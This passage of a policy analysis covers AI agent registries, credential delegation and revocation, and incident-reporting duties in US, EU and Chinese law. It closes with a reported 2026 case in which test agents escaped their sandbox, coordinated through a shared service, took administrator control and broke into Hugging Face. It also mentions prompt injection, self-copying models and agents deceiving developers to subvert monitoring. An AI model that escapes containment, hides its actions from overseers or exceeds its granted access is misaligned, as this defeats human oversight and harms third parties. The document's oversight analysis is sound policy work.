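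In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) instead propose that agents be required to register before they can take part in the economy. Each entry would tie an agent to a responsible person and to legal documents, written partly in code, that define what it may do. Before the agent acted, software called a "legal interlock" would compare the proposed act with those documents. It could allow, deny or forward the act, or refer it to a human. The other party's interlock would run its own comparison.

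If the shop's agent tried to place a $5,000 order against a $1,000 limit, the interlock would stop it, while Werbach's bond would compensate someone afterwards. But the interlock can enforce only the rules that somebody thought to write. Blycha and colleagues acknowledge that a spending limit and a list of approved customers would both let through a price promotion that misleads people. They would have another AI system judge such cases, which brings back some of the unreliability that the written rules were meant to avoid. They also list empirical validation as an open question, so the architecture has not yet been shown to work.

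### The AI AGENT Act

A bill from Senator Mark Warner would create a narrower register in US law. Tech Policy Press' *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation* calls it the first federal bill to deal with the power of AI agents. The bill is mainly a competition measure that would give people the right to appoint an AI agent to shop, post or manage accounts for them on large online platforms. The agent's provider would first have to register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency.

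The June discussion draft of the *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026) shows how registration might work. It covers platforms with more than 50 million US customers or subscribers. The FTC could let providers register by attesting to their own compliance. The commission or a recognised certifier would then have 180 days to evaluate the registration. The draft does not clearly require providers to wait for the result before getting access, so a provider could apparently operate for half a year on its own attestation. Certified providers would be presumed compliant, though others could rebut that presumption. No certifier could draw most of its revenue from a single provider or platform. The FTC could deregister a provider that breached its duties.

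The draft is weaker than Hadfield's scheme in several ways. It allows a platform to turn away an unregistered provider's agent but doesn't require this. An agent must record its actions in real time, but it shows the records to its user, who may already have told it to delete some. The Office of Senator Mark Warner's summary of the draft, *AI AGENT Act*, describes a registry of trusted AI agents, but the draft registers providers. One entry could therefore cover millions of agents, and removing it would cut off all of that provider's customers.

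Davis Wright Tremaine, a US law firm, found the same basic structure in the bill as introduced, along with important gaps. The bill does not settle when an agent can legally bind its user, or who pays when an authenticated agent does something nobody authorised. It also assumes that agents will enter platforms through a separate interface. An agent that takes over the user's browser looks like the user, so no one would check its registration.

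Congress has not enacted the bill. Warner introduced it on July 21, 2026, and it went to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation, according to the official record of S. 5051 (U.S. Senate, *AI AGENT Act of 2026*, 2026). There is no sign that the committee has acted since. In *'I'm not a doomer'*, a September interview in The Straits Times, Warner said that only a set of safety protocols could pass in the short term. If the bill does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January, it will lapse and a senator would have to reintroduce it. Democrats, Warner's party, will control both chambers of the next Congress, but Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) write in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that it is still unclear how that Congress will approach AI.

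### What the label attaches to

All of these registers need an agent identifier, and whoever designs it has to decide what it identifies. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) distinguishes four possibilities that people often confuse. The table applies them to the shop.

| The label attaches to | In the shop | What it leaves unknown |
|---|---|---|
| The model | The trained weights | Which of the many businesses using the model acted |
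| The configured agent | The model with its instructions, tools and passwords | Whether someone has since altered the instructions |
| The running process | One program on one server, perhaps for minutes | What the program will do next |
| The grant of authority | Permission to spend up to $1,000 an order on stock this month | Whether the holder is the agent the owner meant |

A court most needs to identify the grant of authority, because it leads back to a person. An engineer trying to stop a runaway program needs to know which process to kill. A useful identifier therefore has to connect several of these levels.

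Hadfield and colleagues describe a design for registering agents that came out of an August 2026 workshop of 25 people from AI companies, universities, standards bodies and regulators. An agent would register with a third party and receive an identifier that works like a licence plate. The identifier would mean little by itself, but the registry could trace it to a legal person. A separate "agent profile", much like the agent card that Chan and colleagues describe, would include evaluations of the underlying models, the agent's provider and who approved its permissions.

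Registration and identification do not guarantee that an agent will behave well. In a technique called prompt injection, someone can hide instructions in a web page that an agent reads, and the agent may follow them as if they came from its owner. The agent's identifier remains valid even while it follows those instructions.

### Sub-agents and copies

An agent that starts other agents has to pass on some of its authority. Otsuka and colleagues state the basic rule that each step may narrow the permitted actions but never widen them. If the shop's agent may spend $1,000, it can give a sub-agent a credential worth $200, and that sub-agent can pass on $200 or less. A supplier would follow the chain of credentials back to the owner before accepting an order.

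Putting a spending limit on each sub-agent's credential does not limit what the group can spend in total. Ten sub-agents limited to $200 each could still spend $2,000 between them. Someone, most likely the payment firm, has to keep a running total for the group.

Technical standards are not ready for long chains of delegation. OAuth, the widely used system that lets one application act for a user on another, handles a single step of delegation well. Otsuka and colleagues found no deployed standard for verifying several steps in a row, though agents already need one. Arbel and colleagues cite the developer's claim that Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, can direct up to 100 sub-agents on one task. Registering each sub-agent separately would fill a registry with entries for programs that had already stopped running, so it makes more sense to register the agent at the top and let it issue short-lived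 credentials to those below.

Copying is harder to deal with, because an agent duplicated together with its passwords and keys presents the same identifier as the original. Otsuka and colleagues conclude that nobody can enforce uniqueness without tying the identifier to a particular piece of hardware. A registry might notice two copies in use at once, but a business may have good reasons to run many instances of one agent. Hadfield and colleagues would require future identifiers to record an agent's ancestry, including when it splits or merges with another, and to work for agents that exist for 20 milliseconds or 20 years. The standards that Otsuka and colleagues reviewed do not meet this requirement.

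Revocation has to apply to the whole chain of credentials. Under the architecture of Blycha and colleagues, cancelling the main agent's credential would also invalidate every credential derived from it, and other companies' systems would refuse them. A device that had lost contact would keep its authority only until it reached the limits already written into its instructions.

Revoking an agent's authority in software may not immediately end it in law. Under common law, an owner who has presented an agent as authorised stays bound to a supplier who deals with it in good faith and has not heard that its authority has ended. A shopkeeper could cancel an agent at noon and still owe for an order it placed a minute later. Blycha and colleagues would let contracts treat a recorded revocation as notice, but they accept that binding people outside those contracts depends on legislation. Any statute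 that creates an agent register should probably include such a rule, because otherwise owners could remain liable after using the register's most useful power, revocation.

### One purchase from start to finish

Suppose the shop needs 300 candles and its owner has registered the agent with a limit of $1,000 per order. The owner's software first confirms that the underlying model's registration is current. The main agent then starts a sub-agent to do the buying and gives it a credential that is valid for an hour and covers one candle order of up to $600.

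The sub-agent finds a wholesaler and places an order for $540. The wholesaler's system looks up the identifier and verifies a digital signature to confirm that the sub-agent holds the matching secret key. It then traces the credential back to the main agent and checks the price against the limit. The payment firm checks the amount again, subtracts it from what the agent may still spend, and charges the card. Each company keeps a record. The wholesaler still knows the owner only by a pseudonym, and asks the registry for a name if the payment later fails.

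| Fault in the identifier | Where someone would probably notice | How it could get through |
|---|---|---|
| Missing | The wholesaler's lookup | The wholesaler doesn't ask, or the agent uses the owner's browser and passes for a person |
| Forged | The wholesaler's signature check | The wholesaler reads the label but does not verify the signature |
| Borrowed | The payment firm, if the card or the limit doesn't match; otherwise the owner's bank statement | The borrower has the owner's keys and card and stays within the limit |

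The borrowed identifier is the most worrying, because it is genuine and passes the automatic checks. Borrowing identifiers is also close to normal practice. Otsuka and colleagues cite figures in which only 21.9 percent of organisations give agents their own identities, while 45.6 percent run them on shared access keys and the rest on credentials that belonged to a human. Where agents share a key, an investigator could learn which key was used to place an order but not which agent used it.

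A false name on the original application would be worse still, because every later check would succeed and the wholesaler would discover the problem only when it tried to serve court papers. The registry therefore has to verify the owner's identity at the start, as a bank does with a new customer, instead of relying on the owner's word.

### Privacy, cost and control

A register that links agents to people could reveal what those people buy, read and ask for. To limit this, Hadfield and colleagues propose "pairwise pseudonymous identifiers". In identity systems, "pairwise" normally means that each company sees a different identifier for the same agent, so two companies cannot combine their records. A neutral third party would hold sensitive details and release them only through due legal process if the agent had caused harm. This would protect people well against snooping by businesses, but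 less completely against the registry itself, which could still link the identifiers and would attract hackers. The pseudonyms would also hide patterns that an overseer might want to see, such as one agent cheating each of fifty suppliers out of a small amount.

Cost is a problem for small firms and small purchases. In the workshop design, checks are optional and rise with the stakes, so a seller might ignore identity for a box of candles and demand the full profile for a large transfer. Hadfield and colleagues say the system could start from existing standards without new legislation. But the optional version is cheap partly because it drops the duty that Hadfield's model register relies on for enforcement. A wholesaler that expects to earn $100 on an order loses that profit if it turns the agent away. If inspectors caught one unchecked order in a hundred, the penalty would have to exceed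 $10,000 to make refusing every unregistered agent worthwhile. A sensible compromise would be to require checks for a few risky transactions, such as opening bank accounts or renting AI chips, and leave the rest to sellers.

Counterparty checks also give power to the companies that do them. Broughel notes in *Operation Chokepoint for AI Agents* that these would in practice be payment companies, providers of computing power and other firms that deal with agents. The title recalls a US Justice Department campaign of the 2010s that pressured banks over serving lawful but disfavoured businesses. A large platform that sells its own shopping agent might also cite security reasons for excluding a rival's agent.

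Warner's draft includes safeguards against this. Platforms would have to offer access on fair terms, give reasons for a refusal and report it to the FTC, which could overrule an arbitrary one. But the platforms would still write the security standards and could keep an agent out until it met them, so a start-up might run out of money before it won its appeal.

Control of the registry raises a similar concern. Blycha and colleagues want it to be independent of every company that builds or runs agents, but a single company, Nooriam, developed the two protocols their register depends on and currently stewards them. They suggest that an independent standards body could take over stewardship as adoption grows, and a government would be wise to insist on that before making the system compulsory.

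### Agents that never register

The people most likely to do harm with an agent are the least likely to register it, and some agents may have no owner to register them. Broughel asks how a law can require anything of an agent with nobody behind it to comply. The usual reply is that even such an agent has to buy computing power, move money and make contracts, so the law can place the duty on whoever sells to it.

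That reply holds only to the extent that the agent needs lawful trade. A thief's agent can run on stolen computing power, and an open-weight agent can run on its owner's machine. Blycha and colleagues cite a simplified test by Anthropic's Frontier Red Team that made it trivial to break into each computer. In four of five trials, an openly available model copied itself to all eight computers in a network. A registry would not have stopped the copying, but the copies could not have got money or data from companies that demanded an identifier.

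Strict checks could also push agents toward cryptocurrency, which has no built-in identity check and no way to reverse a payment. Hadfield and colleagues suggest that developers train their agents to refuse cryptocurrency unless a human has explicitly authorised it. This would restrain ordinary agents built by well-known companies, but someone who controls an open-weight model could train it to stop refusing.

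The checks' effectiveness depends heavily on how many honest agents have registered. If only one agent in ten has an identifier, a wholesaler that insists on one turns away nine-tenths of its automated customers, nearly all of them harmless. If 95 percent have one, the wholesaler loses few customers by insisting, and a missing identifier becomes a reason for suspicion. Blycha and colleagues want registration from the outset because each unregistered agent that goes into use is another potential customer that businesses would lose by requiring identifiers.

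## What the law makes companies disclose, and how fast

Most registers of agents are still proposals, but the companies that build the most powerful models already have legal duties to disclose and report. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the start of 2027. The European Union's AI Act applies to developers of general-purpose models, and China requires companies to file details of their algorithms and public AI services. The United States has no general federal statute, although the White House said in October 2026 that reporting was "not optional".

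Lawmakers wrote the US state laws mainly with catastrophes in mind, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon. These laws often don't cover an agent that cheats a supplier or breaks into a company's server.

### California, New York and Illinois

The California and New York laws have almost the same text. Both cover "frontier developers", meaning anyone who has trained or started to train a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, the threshold in Biden's revoked order. Frontier developers that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year count as "large" and have more duties.

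California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's archive of AI legislation as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires a large developer to publish a safety framework, follow it and review it every year. When the developer releases a new model, it must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk and describe how far outsiders took part in them. Normally every three months, it must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks from using its own models internally. This reporting matters for agents because developers can use agents in-house long before customers see them.

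New York also requires registration. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. The statement lists the company's names, addresses, main owners and three contacts, and the company must renew it at least every two years. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original act in December 2025 and the amended version on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The state opened its registration portal on November 10, as Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026) reports.

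This register is much more limited than the one Hadfield proposed. It lists companies rather than agents, so it cannot be used to trace an agent, and customers don't have to consult it. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is a small sum for a firm with revenue above $500 million. The Paypers (2026) reports that a spokesperson declined to explain how the state would take action against companies that don't register. The act requires large developers to share the cost of the new Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), which oversees them and receives their reports.

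California relies more on employees than New York does. Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) shows that SB 53 protects whistleblowers, whereas New York has the registration programme. But the new protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer in another team who noticed an agent misbehaving would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

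Illinois's SB 315 has similar requirements and adds independent audits of safety compliance, according to The Paypers. This makes it the only one of the three laws that requires an outside check on a developer's compliance. SB 53 requires large developers to describe their use of outside assessors but does not require them to hire any.

### Deadlines and penalties

The table compares the main reporting and filing duties. "Provider" is the EU's term for the company that develops a model or system and puts it on the market.

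| Law | Who must report | What triggers a report | When the clock starts | Deadline | Recipient | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Frontier developers | A critical safety incident | The developer discovers the incident | 15 days | Office of Emergency Services | $1 million per violation, for large developers only |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 1, 2027 | Frontier developers whose models are developed, deployed or operating in the state | A critical safety incident | The developer determines that one has occurred, or learns facts that support a reasonable belief | 72 hours | DIGIT | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation, for large developers only |
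| Both state laws, urgent cases | Frontier developers | An incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | The developer discovers the risk | 24 hours | Police or another suitable authority | As above |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | Providers | A serious incident | Not fixed in the Act | "Without undue delay" | EU AI Office | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
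| EU AI Act, high-risk systems (postponed) | Providers | A serious incident | The provider becomes aware of the incident | 15 days, or 10 for a death and 2 for severe disruption of critical infrastructure | National market surveillance authority | Set by member states |
| China's algorithm rules | Services able to influence public opinion or mobilise people | The launch of a service | The launch | 10 working days | Cyberspace Administration of China | 100,000 yuan (about $14,000), and possible suspension |

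California and New York require smaller frontier developers to report incidents too, but only large developers face civil penalties for failing to report. A start-up that trained a frontier model before earning $500 million would break the law if it didn't report an incident, but it would face no fine under that law.

New York's deadline is much shorter than California's, but the difference in when they start may matter more. Suppose an agent deceives its developer on March 1, 2027. An engineer finds altered logs on May 10, and an internal review confirms on May 24 that the deception was a critical safety incident. If the logs supported a reasonable belief that an incident had occurred, New York's 72 hours would end on May 13. California's SB 53 does not define "discovering", so the company could argue that its fifteen days began when the review confirmed the incident and would end on June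 8.

New York's wording therefore stops a company from delaying its report by putting off a formal conclusion. It does not address the delay in detection, which here was the ten weeks before May 10, because neither state's deadline runs from the day a reasonably careful company would have noticed.

Most people would not see the resulting report, because both states exempt incident reports from their public records laws and will publish only anonymised summaries, California from January 2027 and New York a year later. Neither law requires the developer to tell the victim. The owner of a computer that an agent broke into might still learn of the break-in if another law requires disclosure or the developer volunteers the information.

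### When nobody is hurt

California and New York define a "critical safety incident" in the same four ways:

- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their alteration or removal, that results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury
- a frontier model's use of "deceptive techniques against the frontier developer to subvert the controls or monitoring"

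A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve certain conduct by the model, such as carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight or evading its developer's control. If an agent attacked a company by itself and caused $20 million in damage, the attack would probably not qualify.

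Only the deception clause can apply when nobody has suffered harm. It covers deception only outside tests designed to elicit it, and only if the model acted "in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". An agent that unexpectedly deceived its testers during an ordinary coding test could still fall under the clause.

The clause is narrow in other ways. It requires deception, so it does not cover an agent that openly uses access someone failed to secure. The agent must also deceive the frontier developer, so lying to a supplier or customer does not count. If an agent running the online shop hid its spending from the owner, the developer's own monitoring might be unaffected. The developer is also the first to judge whether the deception materially increased catastrophic risk, and it has reasons to conclude that the deception did not.

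A federal document defines an incident in a way that fits agents much better. On October 16, 2026, three federal agencies, including the standards body NIST and the National Security Agency, published ten practices for handling incidents while training and evaluating agents. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains their new term, "SI control incident", in which "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the administration's name for AI. Such an incident occurs when an agent takes "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the rules, controls or security measures its operator imposed. The agencies' examples include unauthorised financial transactions and messages to outsiders.

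Hoefer (2026) points out in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that an event of this type counts even if it affects no one outside the developer. The agencies also define a near-miss as an event that fell short of an incident but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. They exclude actions that an attacker caused, for instance by hiding instructions in a web page, because the agent was then following someone's orders.

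Suppose the shop's agent guesses a wholesaler's password, copies a list of rivals' prices and deletes the entry from its own activity log. Nobody is injured, and the agent has fooled its operator rather than its developer, so neither state law would require a report. The federal definition would count this as a control incident, as long as nobody had told the agent to do it. But the ten practices are voluntary, so the federal definition creates no duty to report it.

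### Europe's two sets of duties

The EU's AI Act regulates powerful general-purpose models separately from risky uses of AI. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold, poses "systemic risk". The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents. These duties began in August 2025, and a year later the Commission gained the power to fine developers for breaches.

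Whether the duties for high-risk systems apply depends on what a system is for. An agent that only sold candles would not normally be high-risk, but one intended to recruit and dismiss staff, as Luna does, would be. Its provider would have to register it in an EU database before putting it on the market and report serious incidents afterwards. Unlike the US state laws, the Act also places a duty on operators. A business using a high-risk system must immediately inform the provider and the authorities if it identifies a serious incident.

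Companies were due to meet the high-risk requirements from August 2026. In May, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them to December 2, 2027, for uses such as hiring, and to August 2, 2028, for AI built into regulated products. The incident reporting requirement for high-risk systems will have little effect until the rules that classify those systems apply.

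The Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction that "directly or indirectly leads to" any of these harms: death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or a breach of EU legal obligations that protect fundamental rights. Including breaches of these obligations makes the definition wider than California's. An AI hiring agent that rejected applicants because of their ethnicity could cause a serious incident without injuring anyone. A near-miss would not count, because one of the listed harms must have occurred.

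The Commission's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models goes a little further. Developers that follow it report serious cybersecurity breaches within five days, including when a model copies its own weights out of the developer's systems. This is more useful for dealing with an escaping agent than a test based on injury.

### One system, one occurrence, one culprit

The Commission's draft guidelines on Article 73, the part of the Act that covers incidents with high-risk systems, suit incidents caused by one malfunctioning machine better than those caused by a group of agents. *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* (Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz, 2026) criticises the draft for assuming that one system fails on one occasion and that one party is to blame.

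Agents can cause harm together even when none of them does anything unusual. Fernández Ashman and colleagues cite pricing algorithms in Germany's fuel market that reacted to one another until prices rose, although nobody had told them to collude. If agents at twenty online shops did the same and customers overpaid by €100,000 in total, each shop's share would be only €5,000. No provider would see a serious incident in its own records, and none could easily show that its agent had caused the loss.

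An incident can also consist of many small steps. In 2025, attackers used Anthropic's Claude in a hacking campaign by splitting the work into tasks that each looked innocent. Fernández Ashman and colleagues argue that the draft guidelines would not clearly make this reportable, since the harm built up over many tasks. They want the Commission to recognise cumulative harm and failures that arise from interaction. They also want a channel for reports from users, researchers and whistleblowers, which the draft lacks. California and New York accept reports from the public.

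The criticism seems right about the guidelines, but weaker against the Act. The Act's phrase "directly or indirectly" is broad enough to include an agent that contributed to a harm without causing all of it. Some of the evidence comes from simpler technology, such as the trading programs involved in the 2010 "Flash Crash". That evidence shows that automated systems can amplify one another's actions, but not how often today's agents do so. Even with better guidelines, each company would see only its own agent. Somebody would have to combine the companies' records, and a regulator could do this only if companies reported events that looked minor to each of them.

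### China's filings

China relies more on filing before or soon after launch than on incident reports. Since March 2022, companies whose recommendation algorithms can influence public opinion or mobilise people have had to file the algorithm's type, its use and their own assessment of it with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator. Rules in force since August 2023 extend this duty to generative AI services with the same potential influence and also require a security assessment.

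The regulator therefore knows which public services exist and who provides them, while American officials have no comparable register. But the filings describe algorithms and services, so the regulator could not use them to trace a particular purchase to the agent that made it. The generative AI rules also do not cover systems that a company uses only internally.

Providers that find illegal content must report it to the authorities and correct the model, even if no one has been hurt. This duty reflects the state's concern with what AI services publish, but an agent can do damage without publishing anything. Separate rules, in force since November 2025, cover cybersecurity incidents in general. Operators of critical infrastructure have one hour to report the more serious incidents, and most other network operators have four. These are the shortest deadlines discussed here, but they apply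 to an agent's misconduct only if it amounts to a cybersecurity incident.

### The federal position in the United States

No general federal statute requires AI developers to report dangerous behaviour by their models. CNA, a Singapore broadcaster, reported in September 2026 that a company that discovers such behaviour in testing may have no clear duty to disclose it unless there has been a data breach, an effect on investors, harm to consumers or another event that an existing law covers.

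Some of those laws could apply to an agent. Public companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors. All 50 states require notice when a breach exposes certain personal information. The FTC could act against a developer that concealed known dangers while advertising its systems as safe. None of these laws depends on whether the agent did something it had no permission to do, which is the first thing an overseer of agents would want to know.

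President Trump's administration initially preferred voluntary commitments from companies. In late September, the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI signed a one-page accord at the White House. They voluntarily committed to internal evaluations, audits by an outside firm and reviews by each company's board, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. Trump called the standards "morally binding". In a December follow-up, the companies promised to set up internal teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026) adds that they want an independent committee, which will assess their compliance, to meet by January 31, 2027.

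On October 9, after Anthropic told the government that its models had used government systems without authorisation, a White House task force declared that companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and remedy any harm. Trump had announced the task force, called the Super Intelligence Force, five days earlier. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) prints the full statement, which calls the process "not optional". The statement cites no statute, does not define an incident, names no penalty and gives no deadline more exact than "immediately".

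On October 17, Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and head of the task force, cited the same events to explain why it was considering mandatory reporting, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). His statement casts doubt on how mandatory reporting already was. The task force's recommendations are due around February 1, 2027, 120 days after it was created. CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* shows that officials were still working on national reporting standards in mid-November.

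A large developer would still be unwise to ignore the statement. The administration has already made Anthropic suspend access to a model, and it could put pressure on an uncooperative company in other ways. But such pressure works best on the few firms that regularly deal with the White House. A smaller developer cannot tell from the statement which events to report, or what would happen if it reported late.

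By November, officials were also encouraging companies to report. Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, relaying a Bloomberg report, describes a request that agencies limit liability for cybersecurity incidents for 12 months so that AI companies would report serious ones. CNA's account of the same meeting mentions protection for operators of critical infrastructure. In terms of Kaplow and Shavell's model, the administration had moved from hinting at a larger penalty for silence to reducing the legal risk of reporting. That is probably more useful while the penalty remains undefined, although agencies cannot waive lawsuits by private victims.

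State law could also give federal guidance some legal force. California may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document as a substitute for its own reporting rules if the federal standards are at least substantially equivalent. A developer that chose to follow the federal standards would then violate SB 53 if it failed to meet them. New York has a similar provision and would also require copies of the federal reports. If the task force produced a good standard, companies that opted in could therefore be legally bound by it before Congress acted.

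### Bills in Congress

Among the pending federal bills, the AI Incident Reporting Act deals with notifying the government, while the AI Agent Accountability Act deals with liability. CNA describes one bill that would require companies to report dangerous behaviour, such as attempts to evade human oversight, before it causes harm. This would cover much of what SB 53 leaves out, since developers would have to report even an agent's failed attempt to escape supervision.

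Senators are also considering a "duty of care", under which AI companies would have to show that they had taken reasonable steps to prevent harm. One proposal would let the Secretary of Commerce seek evidence of those steps. Such a duty could improve reporting indirectly, because a company that had to prove it was careful would find it harder to justify never checking its agents' logs.

Under a draft bill from Anthropic, summarized by the law firm Baker Botts in *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the largest developers would report major safety incidents to the Department of Commerce. Outside evaluators registered with the department would regularly review each developer and have 72 hours to report certain imminent risks, so someone other than the company under review would also have a duty to report. The draft would override some state laws on incident reporting, and whether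 it improved on them would depend on how Congress defined an incident.

Any bill that Congress has not passed by the time its session ends in early January will lapse, as Warner's would.

### Duties for companies and none for agents

Nearly all these duties fall on companies. An agent's behaviour can trigger a report under SB 53, but the agent does not have to write it and faces no penalty. Clayton also places responsibility on the company: "If your product does that, you are responsible." O'Keefe and colleagues propose placing legal duties on agents directly, but none of the laws described here does so.

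This is sensible as long as a company can be fined and an agent can't. But of the companies involved, the state laws apply to only the developer. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026) advises that buying an ordinary AI application does not by itself bring a business under the developer requirements. So the shop's owner, who can see the refunds and complaints, doesn't have to report to New York, and the developer may never learn of them. A developer could close part of this gap by requiring business customers to tell it about serious misconduct, but neither state makes it do so.

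### Is transparency enough for now?

Supporters of these laws regard disclosure as a first stage. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* describes California's approach as starting with structured transparency and building the evidence for later regulation, without halting the development of a technology with great economic and scientific value. The state's legislators found that developers' voluntary reports were too inconsistent to protect the public. A common legal format would let officials compare companies, and they can enforce the ban on materially false statements.

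Hoefer makes a good case for incident reports in particular. Many reports together can show which controls fail repeatedly and which alarming behaviour rarely leads to harm, while a single strange event is easy to dismiss. Testers would know what to look for, and insurers could see which precautions reduce losses. Hoefer also recognises that a candid report can help a plaintiff or prosecutor prove what a company knew and when.

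Critics can point to how much lawmakers gave up. AI Safety Newsletter's *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature* calls SB 53 the "weaker sequel" to SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. Lawmakers also narrowed SB 53 itself before it became law. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, an earlier version would have applied to developers with more than $100 million in revenue and required them to disclose whether they could still shut down a model under their control during a critical incident. The enacted text doesn't require that disclosure, although an overseer dealing with an agent loose on someone else's network would want that information among the first things.

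The laws also let each developer set much of its own standard. A large developer can be fined for breaking its safety framework, so it can reduce that risk by promising less. New York tries to limit this by requiring frameworks to describe "in detail" how a company handles each subject, while California requires them to describe only how it "approaches" each one. Neither law sets a level of risk at which a developer must stop.

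The more damaging criticism is that the laws are poorly suited to their supporters' own goal of collecting evidence. Doing so requires many reports of minor failures, as in aviation, but SB 53 and the RAISE Act mostly require reports only after deaths, injuries or catastrophe. California's first annual summary, due from January 2027, could be almost empty even after a year in which developers disclosed many incidents with agents. Readers might then take the lack of reports as a sign of safety, when the main reason would be the law's narrow definition of a reportable incident.

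Lawmakers could fix this without deciding what level of safety to require. They could adopt the federal definition of a control incident, include near-misses and keep the reports confidential. New York may not need a new statute, because the RAISE Act allows DIGIT to consider additional reporting requirements that further safety and transparency. A developer might challenge a DIGIT rule for covering more incidents than the legislature chose to, so an explicit amendment would be legally safer.

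## How reporting worked in the agent incidents of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The incident is the fullest test so far of whether news of an agent's misconduct reaches the people who could stop it. OpenAI, Hugging Face and outside researchers have published accounts, so most of the events can be dated.

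The case should have been easy because OpenAI was both the developer and the operator of the agents. It also controlled the research environment they ran in, so it could have found out what they were doing without another company's help.

### Warnings before the break-in

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that normally block hacking and meant to keep the agents off the internet and apart from one another. The agents got around these limits by exploiting flaws in a shared internal service and using passwords that other people had left exposed online.

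In its August technical report, OpenAI traces the problem to the spring. Agents in training had begun leaving notes for one another on the shared service, which became an improvised message board. Around May 26, an internal team saw an agent using the board and saw cases of forbidden internet access. The activity continued through June.

On June 27, a security tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and found that the agents were using the service as a message board and as a route into the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. On July 5, after an outage, responders found that agents had gained administrator-level control of the service. OpenAI took it offline, rebuilt it and resumed its cyber tests on July 7, and agents were back on the internet the next day.

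OpenAI says that the message board and its significance "were not apparent" in early July to the leaders responsible for incident response. Responders had identified the board on June 27, eight days before they investigated the outage, but the information had not reached those leaders.

The agents compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems between July 11 and 13. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion on its own and disclosed it on July 16. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but as a worried customer asking whether the intruder had affected its data. Another alert on July 19 led OpenAI's staff to begin stopping the tests about five and a half hours later. On July 20 they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials after the break-in. OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly on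 July 21.

### How long recognition took

On July 20, OpenAI recognized that its own models were probably responsible for the break-in at Hugging Face, nine days after the first confirmed leak of Hugging Face's internal data on July 11. The delay could easily have been longer, because the alert on July 19 concerned agents that were attacking OpenAI's own infrastructure, which OpenAI says played no part in the break-in. If those agents had not attacked OpenAI's systems, OpenAI might have learned of its models' role only from Hugging Face's investigators, who had found the name of an OpenAI server in their evidence.

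Recognition took 55 days from the first sightings around May 26, and 23 days from the alert on June 27. These delays occurred because staff had already seen the agents misbehave but did not recognise how serious it was.

OpenAI says its current monitoring, which examines agents' chains of thought and actions, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. This is plausible, although it is easier to design a monitor for an incident that has already happened. Staff had also received an alert two weeks before the break-in, but it did not stop anything. A new rule about responding to alerts may therefore matter more. Teams that receive a severe alert are now expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

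### The legal clocks

The table applies New York's 72-hour deadline and California's 15-day deadline to each date when OpenAI's staff learned something important. The resulting due dates are hypothetical, because New York's law was not yet in force and neither deadline starts unless the event meets the legal definition of an incident.

| Date | What staff had learned | Days from the start of the break-in | 72 hours end | 15 days end |
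|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 26 | Agents were using a message board and had reached the internet | 46 before | May 29 | June 10 |
| June 27 | Agents in a hacking test were using the board and moving into the network | 14 before | June 30 | July 12 |
| July 5 | Agents had taken administrator-level control of an internal service | 6 before | July 8 | July 20 |
| July 19 | Agents were misusing internal accounts again | 8 after | July 22 | August 3 |
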